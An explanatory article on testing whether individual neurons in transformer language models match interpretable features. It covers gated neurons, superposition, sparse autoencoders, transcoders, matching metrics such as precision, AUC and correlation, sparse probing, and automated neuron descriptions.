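# Do single neurons in language models correspond to features? How the match is tested

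## Neurons, hidden dimensions and features

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which stack a few dozen blocks of the same shape. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Each MLP contains thousands of hidden units, which researchers call neurons or sometimes channels. Each neuron produces a single number per token, its activation. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 blocks with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total.

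Interpretability is the study of what trained networks compute and how. One of its older questions is whether a single neuron corresponds to a single intelligible feature, such as French text or the idea of Tuesday. If so, one could understand a layer by examining its neurons one at a time. After 2022 most researchers came to think that neurons in language models usually don't correspond to single features, but work published in 2026 has reopened the question. Testing for a match requires defining both "neuron" and "feature", and it helps to know why anyone would expect them to match.

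### What a neuron computes

At each token position, a transformer maintains a vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Each layer takes a linear projection of this vector as input and adds its output back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. People describe these two steps, projection and addition, as "reading from" and "writing to" the stream.

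In the older and simpler kind of MLP, neuron number i works like this:

aᵢ = ReLU(rᵢ · x)

MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Here x is the residual stream vector after normalisation, and rᵢ is the neuron's read vector, a list of weights as long as x. The dot product rᵢ · x is large when x points in the same direction as rᵢ. The nonlinearity, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result, aᵢ, is the neuron's activation. The layer multiplies each neuron's write vector wᵢ by its activation and adds the sum of these scaled vectors to the stream. There are usually constant offsets too, but they matter little here. A neuron's write vector is the same for every input, so the input affects only how much of it is added.

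Most current models use a gated version instead. *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up MLP layers, lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models with the most common variant, SwiGLU. A gated neuron has two read vectors, called gate and up:

activation = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x)

The output is still the sum of each activation times its write vector. SiLU is a smoothed ReLU, defined as SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). It is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is very negative. In between, it dips to a minimum of about −0.28. Google's Gemma models use a similar curve, GELU, instead.

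"Hidden dimension" has two very different meanings in this literature. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it can mean one of the 14,336 coordinates inside an MLP layer, which are the neurons, or one of the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream.

### Why neurons are special axes and stream coordinates mostly are not

A layer's activations form a vector, which can be described in infinitely many coordinate systems. The argument for using the neurons as axes is that the architecture singles them out by applying the nonlinearity to each neuron separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis. The architecture doesn't single out axes in the residual stream in this way, because layers read from it and write to it through matrices, which can be adjusted to cancel a rotation.

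A layer with two neurons and a residual stream with two coordinates shows the difference. Neuron 1 has (1, 0) as both its read and write vector, and neuron 2 has (0, 1) for both. If the input is x = (2, −1), the dot products are 2 and −1, the ReLU turns them into activations of 2 and 0, and the layer writes (2, 0) to the residual stream.

Now we rotate the residual stream by about 53 degrees, which sends a point (p, q) to (0.6p − 0.8q, 0.8p + 0.6q). The input becomes (2, 1). We rotate the neurons' read and write vectors too, so neuron 1's become (0.6, 0.8) and neuron 2's become (−0.8, 0.6). The dot products are 0.6×2 + 0.8×1 = 2 and −0.8×2 + 0.6×1 = −1, the same as before, so the activations are still 2 and 0. The layer writes 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which is the old output (2, 0) after the same rotation. If we do this to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, from the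 embedding to the final step that produces the token probabilities, every coordinate of the stream has a new meaning, but the neurons' activations and the model's predictions stay exactly the same.

Rotating the neurons, by contrast, changes the function the layer computes. Suppose we leave the stream as it was, apply the rotation to the pair of dot products before the ReLU, and undo it afterwards. The pair (2, −1) becomes (2, 1). Both numbers are now positive, so the ReLU does nothing, and undoing the rotation gives back (2, −1). The layer used to write (2, 0). The safe changes to ReLU neurons are reordering them and doubling a neuron's read vector while halving its write vector, neither of which blends two neurons together.

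Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved the general result about the stream in *SliceGPT*, a method for compressing models. Their theorem covers transformers that use RMSNorm, a normalisation that divides the vector by its length, because rotation doesn't change lengths. LayerNorm, an older normalisation, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction where all coordinates are equal. SliceGPT first moves this subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices so that the theorem applies.

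In practice the theory holds, with one qualification. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that randomly rotating a trained RMSNorm transformer barely changed its loss of about 3.02. But in an unrotated model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that sometimes took extreme values, which would be very unlikely if the axes were arbitrary. The paper rules out LayerNorm and rounding error as causes and provisionally attributes the extreme values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales updates one coordinate at a time. A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, also points to Adam, because rotating a network's parameters before training and rotating them back afterwards gives the same model under plain gradient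 descent but not under Adam. So training can give stream coordinates some special status, even though the function the model computes doesn't require it.

A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with single neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. It also affects where to look for them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of units that would reproduce its choice between singular and plural verbs. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were neuron activations than when they were coordinates of the MLP's output, one matrix multiplication later. Earlier comparisons had often used those outputs as the "neuron" baseline. Arora and colleagues suspect that the privileged basis explains the gap, though their experiment doesn't isolate it as the cause.

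### A gated neuron has two signs

A ReLU neuron's activation is zero or positive, but a gated neuron's can also be strongly negative, in which case the layer subtracts a multiple of the neuron's write vector from the stream. For example, if a neuron's gate vector is (1, 0) and its up vector is (0, 1), the input (3, 3) gives an activation of about 8.6, and (3, −3) gives about −8.6. The activation is much smaller when the gate side is negative, at about −0.4 for (−3, 3) and 0.4 for (−3, −3).

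So the neuron responds strongly to two quite different inputs, and it does opposite things in response. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat it as two units, one for each sign. (The terms "signed neuron" and "pole" both refer to one of these halves.) The reasoning goes as follows. Write G for gate · x and U for up · x. When G is large, SiLU(G) is nearly G, so the activation is nearly G × U, and by ordinary algebra

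G × U = ¼ [(U + G)² − (U − G)²].

U + G is the dot product of x with the vector up + gate, and U − G is the dot product with up − gate. With the gate open, a large positive activation therefore means that x lies well along up + gate and not much along up − gate, and a large negative one means the reverse. The vectors up + gate and up − gate serve as the effective read vectors of the positive and negative units. Shabalin and Piotrowski derive them differently, by finding the small change to x that would raise the activation fastest. This change lies along up ± gate when G and U are of similar size. They checked the prediction on 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, and the average directions at high activation roughly agreed with it. If each neuron counts as two units, one positive and one negative, a layer with 10,240 neurons has 20,480 units to test.

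Most neurons can have positive or negative activations because their gate and up vectors are close to perpendicular. If the two vectors pointed the same way, G and U would always share a sign and the activation would never be negative. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined 12 models and found many neurons in which these two vectors are nearly perpendicular but still seem to stand for the same concept, which they call double checking. They also point out that flipping the signs of both the up vector and the write vector doesn't change what a neuron does. Comparisons between neurons should take this into account, since which activations count as positive is an accident of training.

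The split into two is a simplification, since it is based on high activations. G and U can have four combinations of signs, and those that produce weak activations can matter too. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool for looking at all four, describes a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose write vector corresponds closely to the word "again". The gate is positive and the up side negative in 67.7% of its activations, and the strongest of those come before adverbs like "meanwhile" and "instead". The cases where "again" is a likely next word occur when both sides are negative, which happens 17.3% of the time and produces only small positive activations, so a list of the neuron's largest activations would miss them.

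### What people mean by a feature

The word "feature" is hard to define, even for the researchers who made it standard. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions in their toy-models paper. The first is any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat" does. The second is any property that humans understand, but a model might well use properties that nobody has thought of. The third is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote the paper with the third definition in mind, though they admit that it is slightly circular. It is an awkward choice for testing whether neurons match features, because it defines features in terms of neurons.

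People who test neurons use "feature" for at least four kinds of object. The simplest kind is a labelled property. For example, a researcher marks every token in a text as French or not French, and the label exists whether or not any model has learned it. A feature can also be a direction, meaning a vector in some layer's activation space, and its strength is how much of that vector the current activation contains. In this sense, a model represents several features at once by adding up their directions, each scaled by its strength. A neuron is also a direction in its layer's activation space, with a single nonzero coordinate, so a feature's direction can be exactly the same as a neuron's.

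Some variables can't be represented along a single line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the seven days of the week around a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to do sums like "two days after Monday". A circle lies in a plane, so this feature is a two-dimensional subspace, and a ReLU neuron that reads one direction in the plane can respond to only an arc of the circle. Finally, a feature can be a set of neurons that do something together that none of them does alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons are active in layer 22 that each respond to other things too. They found no neuron dedicated to "red".

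A neuron can be a feature in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a neuron could fire on all French text and nothing else, and so match the label, while the model also represents the same information along a direction spread over hundreds of other neurons.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemanticity is an observation about a neuron that depends on human judgement of what seems unrelated.

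Superposition is a hypothesis about why a single neuron can respond to several unrelated features. Under this hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, because when one feature is active, others with overlapping directions appear slightly active too. If most features are absent most of the time, overlapping features are rarely active together, and the nonlinearity can filter out much of the interference.

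In the best-known demonstration, from the toy-models paper, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five are usually present, the network represents the two most important at right angles and drops the rest. When each is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring features are then 72 degrees apart, so a fully active feature also shows up in each neighbour at about 0.31 of its strength (cos 72°). It shows up in the two features further away at −0.81, which a ReLU removes. If something like this happens in a real MLP, there are too few neurons for most features to have their own.

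Polysemantic neurons don't imply that a layer has more features than neurons, though. A layer could have exactly as many features as neurons, all perpendicular to one another, and every neuron would still be polysemantic if the features lay at an angle to the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemanticity while trying to train models without superposition. Even when they let only one neuron fire at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic. Their explanation uses a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average cross-entropy loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Language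 models are trained to minimize this loss, so training favors the neuron that mixes two features.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If superposition is the problem, researchers can look for the feature directions themselves instead of studying neurons. The toy-models paper suggested this in 2022, along with building models that have no superposition. By 2023 Bricken and colleagues had concluded, partly from the failed attempt just described, that building such models would not give readable neurons. Gerstner and Schütze trace the work on finding feature directions with sparse autoencoders to Sharkey and colleagues in 2022. Later work in the field followed the approach of two papers from the autumn of 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

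A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on recorded activations from one layer of a language model, which stays fixed. Given an activation vector x, an encoder computes a longer list of numbers f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, each with its own read vector, offset and ReLU. A decoder then rebuilds x as a constant plus f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is a learned direction. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the sum of the f's, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Each unit is a dictionary feature, where dᵢ is its direction and fᵢ measures how active it is. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and judged the features easier to interpret than the neurons. They deliberately chose a fairly weak method,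 about as powerful as an MLP layer, because a stronger algorithm might find structure that the model cannot use.

Transcoders came a little later and are built almost the same way as sparse autoencoders, but they have a different target. A transcoder encodes the *input* of an MLP layer into many rarely active units and uses them to approximate the layer's *output*, so it imitates what the layer computes, whereas a sparse autoencoder only re-describes a state. The training objective is again squared error plus a sparsity penalty. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 units each. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains the motive for the method. Autoencoder features tend to be combinations of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes it very hard to trace how a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after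 it. A transcoder connects the two through individual units with fixed weights. On models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoder units did at least as well as autoencoder features on sparsity, faithfulness and ease of interpretation.

Like a ReLU neuron, a transcoder feature has one read vector and one write vector, both in the coordinates of the residual stream. Researchers can therefore compare its weights directly with those of a real neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski used this comparison to argue that many transcoder features are neurons.

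## What counts as a match between a neuron and a feature

The idea of one neuron per feature combines several claims. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe it as a hope that features and neurons correspond 1:1, so that one neuron would be enough to tell whether a feature is present. For this to be true of a whole layer, five things have to hold:

- **Precision:** when the neuron fires, the feature is present.
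- **Recall:** when the feature is present, the neuron fires.
- **Uniqueness:** no other neuron does the same.
- **Feature coverage:** every feature has such a neuron.
- **Neuron coverage:** every neuron has such a feature.

A neuron that fires only on French nouns has perfect precision for French text but poor recall. One that fires on all French, Spanish and Italian text has perfect recall for French but poor precision. If two neurons both fire on all French text and nothing else, uniqueness fails. Neuron coverage fails if some neurons in a layer never fire, even when every feature has a matching neuron. Feature coverage fails if the model uses a feature that no neuron responds to, even when every neuron has its own feature.

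Depending on which claims fail, features (F) and neurons (N) can pair up in four ways:

| Pattern | Diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | F1 – N1 | One neuron fires on all French text and nothing else, and no other neuron does |
| One-to-many | F1 – N1, N2 | Two neurons hold the sine and cosine of one angle |
| Many-to-one | F1, F2 – N1 | One neuron fires on both Korean text and HTTP requests |
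| Many-to-many | F1 – N1, N2; F2 – N2, N3 | Several neurons are active for "red", and each responds to other things too |

A perfect one-to-one match across a whole layer also requires equal numbers of features and neurons. Zhang and Wang (2026) make this point about sparse autoencoders in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. With too few units, either some features have no unit or some units represent several features. With too many, some units are unused or duplicate others. Researchers can choose the size of an autoencoder, but a language model's architecture fixes its number of neurons. If the superposition hypothesis is right, there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own, though a particular neuron could still match a particular feature perfectly.

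Having one neuron per feature isn't always desirable. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, distinguish modularity, where each unit carries information about at most one feature, from compactness, where each feature occupies only one or a few units. They think a good representation needs modularity but not compactness. Their example is the orientation of an object. If one unit stores the angle in degrees, 1° and 359° are at opposite ends of its range although they are nearly the same orientation. Two units that store the sine and cosine avoid this problem. The terminology is inconsistent. According to *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of metrics, some authors call compactness "completeness", which is Zhang and Wang's word for feature coverage.

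Most searches go through a list of features and pick the best-scoring unit for each. This doesn't show that the unit matches only that feature, because the same unit can be the best match for several. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives the example of "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat", which might all share a unit for "yellow". A search over thousands of neurons will also find some good scores by luck.

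A stricter test finds the unit that best matches a feature, then checks whether that unit's best match is the same feature. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tried this with human concepts and the units of a sparse autoencoder. About 180 concepts passed, 57 of them letters. In the reverse test, a language model wrote rules describing the units, and 46% of those rules matched best with the unit they were written for. The reverse test is easier in one respect, because a language model can describe any set of tokens, while a search for a unit is limited to existing units.

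### One neuron, six scores

Suppose a feature occurs on 1,000 tokens in a text of 1,000,000 tokens. A neuron fires on 900 of those 1,000 tokens and on 20,000 others. For simplicity, its activation is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise.

| | Feature present | Feature absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 900 | 20,000 | 20,900 |
| Neuron silent | 100 | 979,000 | 979,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

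The next table gives six common scores for this neuron. The last column shows the scores recalculated on a balanced sample of all 1,000 feature tokens and 1,000 random other tokens. The neuron fires on about 20 of those other tokens.

| Score | Definition | Full text | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the neuron's firings where the feature is present | 4.3% | 97.8% |
| Recall | Share of feature tokens where the neuron fires | 90% | 90% |
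| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| AUC | Chance that a random feature token has a higher activation than a random other token, counting ties as half | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Correlation | Covariance of activation and label, divided by the product of their standard deviations | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | Dot product of the list of activations and the list of labels, divided by the product of their lengths | 0.20 | 0.94 |

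Whether the neuron looks like an excellent match or a terrible one therefore depends on the measure. On the full text, about 22 of every 23 firings are on tokens without the feature, but the AUC is 0.94 because these 20,000 false positives are only 2% of all tokens without the feature. Accuracy is even less useful for rare features. This neuron is right on 98.0% of tokens, but a neuron that never fired would be right on 99.9%.

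Precision doesn't count the feature tokens that a neuron misses, and it depends heavily on how common the feature is in the sample. It also doesn't show what the false alarms are. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, low precision with high recall could mean that the neuron is polysemantic, or that it represents something more general than the label. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a neuron that always fires has 100% recall. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, but a low F1 doesn't show which of them is low.

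AUC is a weak test of a match because it can stay almost unchanged when a label misses half of the cases it should cover. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 metrics by taking the correct label for a unit, deleting half of the label's positive cases at random, and checking whether the score fell. Correlation fell for 99% of units, but AUC, with the unit as the classifier, fell noticeably for only 53%. For example, if a neuron fires on exactly the 1,000 tokens where a feature is present, its AUC is 1. If the label covers only 500 of those tokens, precision drops to 50% and correlation to 0.71, but AUC is still 0.99975.

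The same weakness shows up in language models. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons that detect two-word phrases such as "social security", using balanced test sets for 1,500 phrases. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neurons had average AUCs of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer. But the text that activated each chosen neuron most strongly contained the phrase in essentially no cases, compared with 75.6% of cases for transcoder features.

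Correlation reflects both kinds of error and the strength of the activations, so a neuron can have a mediocre correlation even if it fires on exactly the right tokens. If its activation is 10 on 100 of the 1,000 feature tokens, 1 on the other 900, and 0 everywhere else, the correlation is only 0.58. Correlation also depends on the sample. Some studies take half of their examples from the inputs that activate a neuron most, which leaves few examples where the feature is present but the neuron is silent. When Oikarinen and colleagues doubled the number of positive labels at random, the correlation fell for 99.9% of units under uniform sampling, but for only 60% under this kind of sampling.

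Cosine similarity works like correlation except that it doesn't subtract the averages first, so a constant background activation can give a good match a low score. If a neuron matches the feature perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 1, adding 0.5 to its activation on every token lowers the cosine similarity to 0.09 but leaves the correlation at 1.

Papers also differ in which number they call precision. The definitions above treat the neuron as a classifier for the feature, as Gurnee and colleagues do. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity, which swaps precision and recall. It reports a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 for 300 descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The neurons fired on 64% of the examples that fitted their descriptions, and 50% of the examples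 on which they fired fitted those descriptions. F1 is 0.56 under either definition.

### Where a neuron starts to fire

Activations vary in strength, so precision, recall and F1 all require a threshold above which a neuron counts as firing. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from AlexNet, an image classifier. Of the 60 images that activated one unit most strongly, 59 were of monarch butterflies. That is a precision of 98%, and an earlier study had counted units as object detectors if their precision on the top 60 images was above 75%. But the dataset contained 1,241 monarch images, so a threshold that only the top 60 images pass gives a recall of just 5%.

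Gale and colleagues then chose the threshold that maximised informedness, which is recall plus the share of non-monarch images below the threshold, minus 1. The unit scored 0.82, compared with 0.88 for the neuron in the worked example. But over 99% of the images above the threshold were not monarchs, and no threshold made the unit a good butterfly detector.

For some units, precision rises steeply with activation. Bricken and colleagues studied a dictionary feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data. Arabic script accounted for 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and the share rose from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% at the strongest. The feature also missed some Arabic tokens, such as several instances of the prefix "al-", and a second Arabic feature fired on exactly those tokens. Low recall can therefore mean that several units split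 a feature.

### Activations, weights and interventions

All of these scores compare activations with a label or with another unit's activations. If the feature is a direction or a dictionary feature, one can also compare weights, usually by taking the cosine similarity between the feature's read vector and the neuron's, and likewise for their write vectors. The similarity required for a match is a practical choice, and no threshold is universal. A third test is to change the neuron's activation and check whether the model behaves as if the feature had changed. The three kinds of test often give the same result, but any two of them can differ.

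A neuron and a feature can have similar activations even when their weights don't align. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined eight transcoder features in Gemma 3 4B that respond to particular positions in a line of text. Seven of them followed the response curve of a single neuron, but for one feature the curves were similar while the weights were not. This can happen because real inputs don't vary in every possible way. Suppose two coordinates of the residual stream are always equal on real inputs. A unit with read vector (1, 0) and a unit with read vector (0, 1) will then have identical activations on every real token, although the cosine similarity of their read vectors is zero. Their activations could differ only on an artificial input that made the two coordinates unequal.

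The weights of a neuron and a feature can also align, at least partly, when their activations don't coincide. Shabalin and Piotrowski took pairs of a transcoder feature and a neuron whose write vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. In 238 pairs the feature fired often enough to test, and the median AUC for predicting its firing from the neuron's activation was 0.977. But 29% of the pairs had an AUC below 0.7. Most of these had different read vectors, so the two units wrote in similar directions in response to different inputs. Cosine similarity also doesn't measure the threshold at which a unit starts to fire, and even when both read and write vectors matched, the feature typically fired only about a third as often as the neuron.

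Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons that seem to track a concept also affect what the model does with it. For example, a model given "The year after 2023 is" should answer 2024. To test a neuron, they would record its activation on the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023, then insert that activation into the original run. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in this way. Swapping large groups did have an effect, and in the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Changing one neuron makes little difference, probably because many others carry the same information.

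Gale and colleagues cite an experiment on image networks in which removing the units most selective for a category tended to harm recognition of that category more than recognition of other categories. They accept the result but still don't consider these units object detectors, because other images also activate them.

An intervention may not confirm an effect estimated from the weights. Multiplying a feature's direction by the model's output weights gives an estimate of which tokens the feature makes more likely. Bricken and colleagues list three ways this estimate can overstate the effect: the feature's activations may be too weak to matter, the feature may fire only where other features have already made those tokens extremely unlikely, or the estimate may not account properly for normalisation. In the second case, if a token has a probability of one in a billion and the feature adds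 3 to its score before the final conversion to probabilities, the probability rises about twentyfold but stays negligible. To rule out these problems for the Arabic feature, they set it to zero on real text. The model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, as expected from the weights.

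## Matching neurons to labelled properties and written descriptions

Researchers have to choose a neuron before they can score it, and one layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons. Some researchers start with a labelled property, such as French text, and look for neurons that track it. Others start with a neuron and try to describe in words when it fires.

### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's internal activations. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, while a sparse probe can use at most k of them. With k = 1, fitting the probe amounts to searching for the single most useful neuron. Gurnee and colleagues used the method roughly as follows:

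1. Collect text with and without the property, label it, and keep some of it back for testing.
2. Run the model on the text and record every neuron's activation. If the property belongs to a whole passage, average the activations over the passage.
3. Rank the neurons, for example by the difference between their average activation with the property and without it.
4. Keep k neurons and fit a classifier to their activations.
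5. Score the classifier on the text kept back, and repeat for other layers and other values of k.

The classifier is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of activations into a probability:

P(property) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b + c₁a₁ + … + cₖaₖ

Here a₁ to aₖ are the activations, and fitting sets the weights c and the offset b.

Ranking neurons one at a time avoids searching every possible set, and a layer of 10,240 neurons contains about 179 billion sets of three. But the three best individual neurons may all carry the same information. For small k, Gurnee and colleagues used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among the neurons left after a first filter. For larger k, they started with many neurons and repeatedly dropped those with the smallest weights.

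Comparing probes that use one neuron (k = 1) with probes that use more shows how widely the model spreads the information. Suppose three neurons all fire on "social security", and each also fires on 99 other phrases that don't activate the other two. If all the phrases are equally common, only 1% of each neuron's firings are on "social security". But all three fire together only on that phrase, so a probe with k = 3 can detect it perfectly.

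But accuracy can jump between k = 1 and k = 3 without superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for living female soccer players. A model might have separate monosemantic neurons for being alive, being female and soccer. A probe using any one of them would do badly, while a probe using all three would do well.

The result also depends on the negative examples. If a probe for politicians compares their names with random tokens, it may find a neuron for people in general. If it compares them only with other people's names, it may find a neuron for anything political, including "The Democratic Party".

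### Phrases in early layers, contexts in middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues probed for over 100 properties in seven Pythia models, which have ungated MLPs and between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The properties included human and programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people.

In the early layers they looked for 21 compound words, such as "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. The negative examples contained one of the two words with a different neighbour. For every compound they found many single neurons that separated the compound from the negative examples almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of that neuron's 20 strongest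 activations were on the "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Adding the activations of three such neurons gave a nearly perfect detector for "social security", much as in the example above.

In the middle layers, by contrast, single neurons seemed to respond to the context of a whole passage, such as French, US patent documents or code in the language Go. The Go neuron fired on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that also use it. Gurnee and colleagues thought these neurons were monosemantic but stressed how hard this is to prove. The French neuron also fired on French names in text in other languages, and many of the code neurons did not fire inside comments. A neuron might also respond to something so rare that random samples would never include it.

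They also found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. Less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. The headings barely lowered the score because they were rare among the random negative examples.

Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, though the number changed little for parts of speech and compound words. Facts about people matched single neurons only in the larger models.

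### The test on 1,500 phrases

Shabalin and Piotrowski applied sparse probing to current gated models in 2026, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. On 113 labelled tasks, single neurons did better on average than single transcoder features for all nine pairs of model and dictionary. In Gemma 3 4B, with the best layer chosen for each task, the mean AUC was 0.877 for neurons and 0.849 for transcoder features. Neurons did better on 70 tasks, transcoder features did better on 18, and 25 were ties.

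The tasks on which neurons did worse were consistently about two-word phrases, so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a larger test of 1,500 such phrases. They chose phrases whose words occur together far more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Each phrase had 1,600 positive examples and 1,600 near misses, half missing the first word and half missing the second.

The paper's text reports a mean AUC of 0.988 for neurons, but this doesn't match the layer averages for single neurons in Gemma 3 4B, which are 0.85 to 0.89. Probes with eight neurons reach 0.98 to 0.99, so the 0.988 figure seems to describe small groups of neurons.

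A high AUC on near misses is weak evidence of what a neuron mainly responds to. Near misses all contain one of the target phrase's two words, so a neuron can score well on them even if it fires more strongly on hundreds of unrelated phrases. The best neuron for a phrase almost never had that phrase in its top activating text, whereas 75.6% of the chosen transcoder features did.

This check is strict, since a neuron fails if it responds to the phrase every time but slightly more strongly to something else. In Qwen 3 4B, 0.6% of the neurons passed, compared with 21.7% of the features in one transcoder. The check can also distinguish between dictionaries that have the same AUC. A second transcoder, trained with a simpler method, had the same AUC as the first, but only 2.6% of its features passed.

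Neurons did better in a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Each layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 128 experts with 704 neurons each, about 90,000 in total, and uses eight experts per token. The best neuron from these experts passed for 20.1% of phrases. The layer also has 2,112 neurons that process every token, and the best of those passed for only 0.9%. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that such models can represent finer distinctions because they have so many more neurons. That would fit the superposition hypothesis, but they tested only one such model.

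### Descriptions written by language models

Probing can only find properties that someone has thought of in advance. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, instead had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read excerpts in which the neuron was highly active, with an activation from 0 to 10 beside each token, and wrote a short description. It then simulated the neuron, using only the description to predict the activation on each token of a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

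Most of the descriptions scored poorly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average score as 0.151. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more. Even GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than humans did. Scores also fell in deeper layers, and the Bau Lab's teaching page *Automated Interpretability* shows them beside a simple baseline, a table of the neuron's average activation for each token regardless of context. A low score is hard to interpret because the neuron may be polysemantic, the concept may have no name, or the description may just be bad.

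Bills and colleagues also tried to find directions that were easier to describe than neurons. They started from random directions, had GPT-4 describe each one, adjusted the direction to raise its score, and repeated. A high final score shows that a direction fits its description, but it doesn't show that the model uses that direction. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a post on the Alignment Forum, applied the same scoring procedure and found that directions from sparse coding, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, scored higher than neurons or directions from two standard statistical methods.

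Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, extended the method to all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. The two can be related, as in one neuron whose strongest positive activations include "Eastern" and "east coast" and whose strongest negative ones concern Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest.

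For each sign of each neuron's activation, a language model wrote 25 candidate descriptions based on 10 to 20 excerpts, and the highest-scoring one went into the database. Candidates for the same neuron could score very differently. In an illustration with five candidates, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

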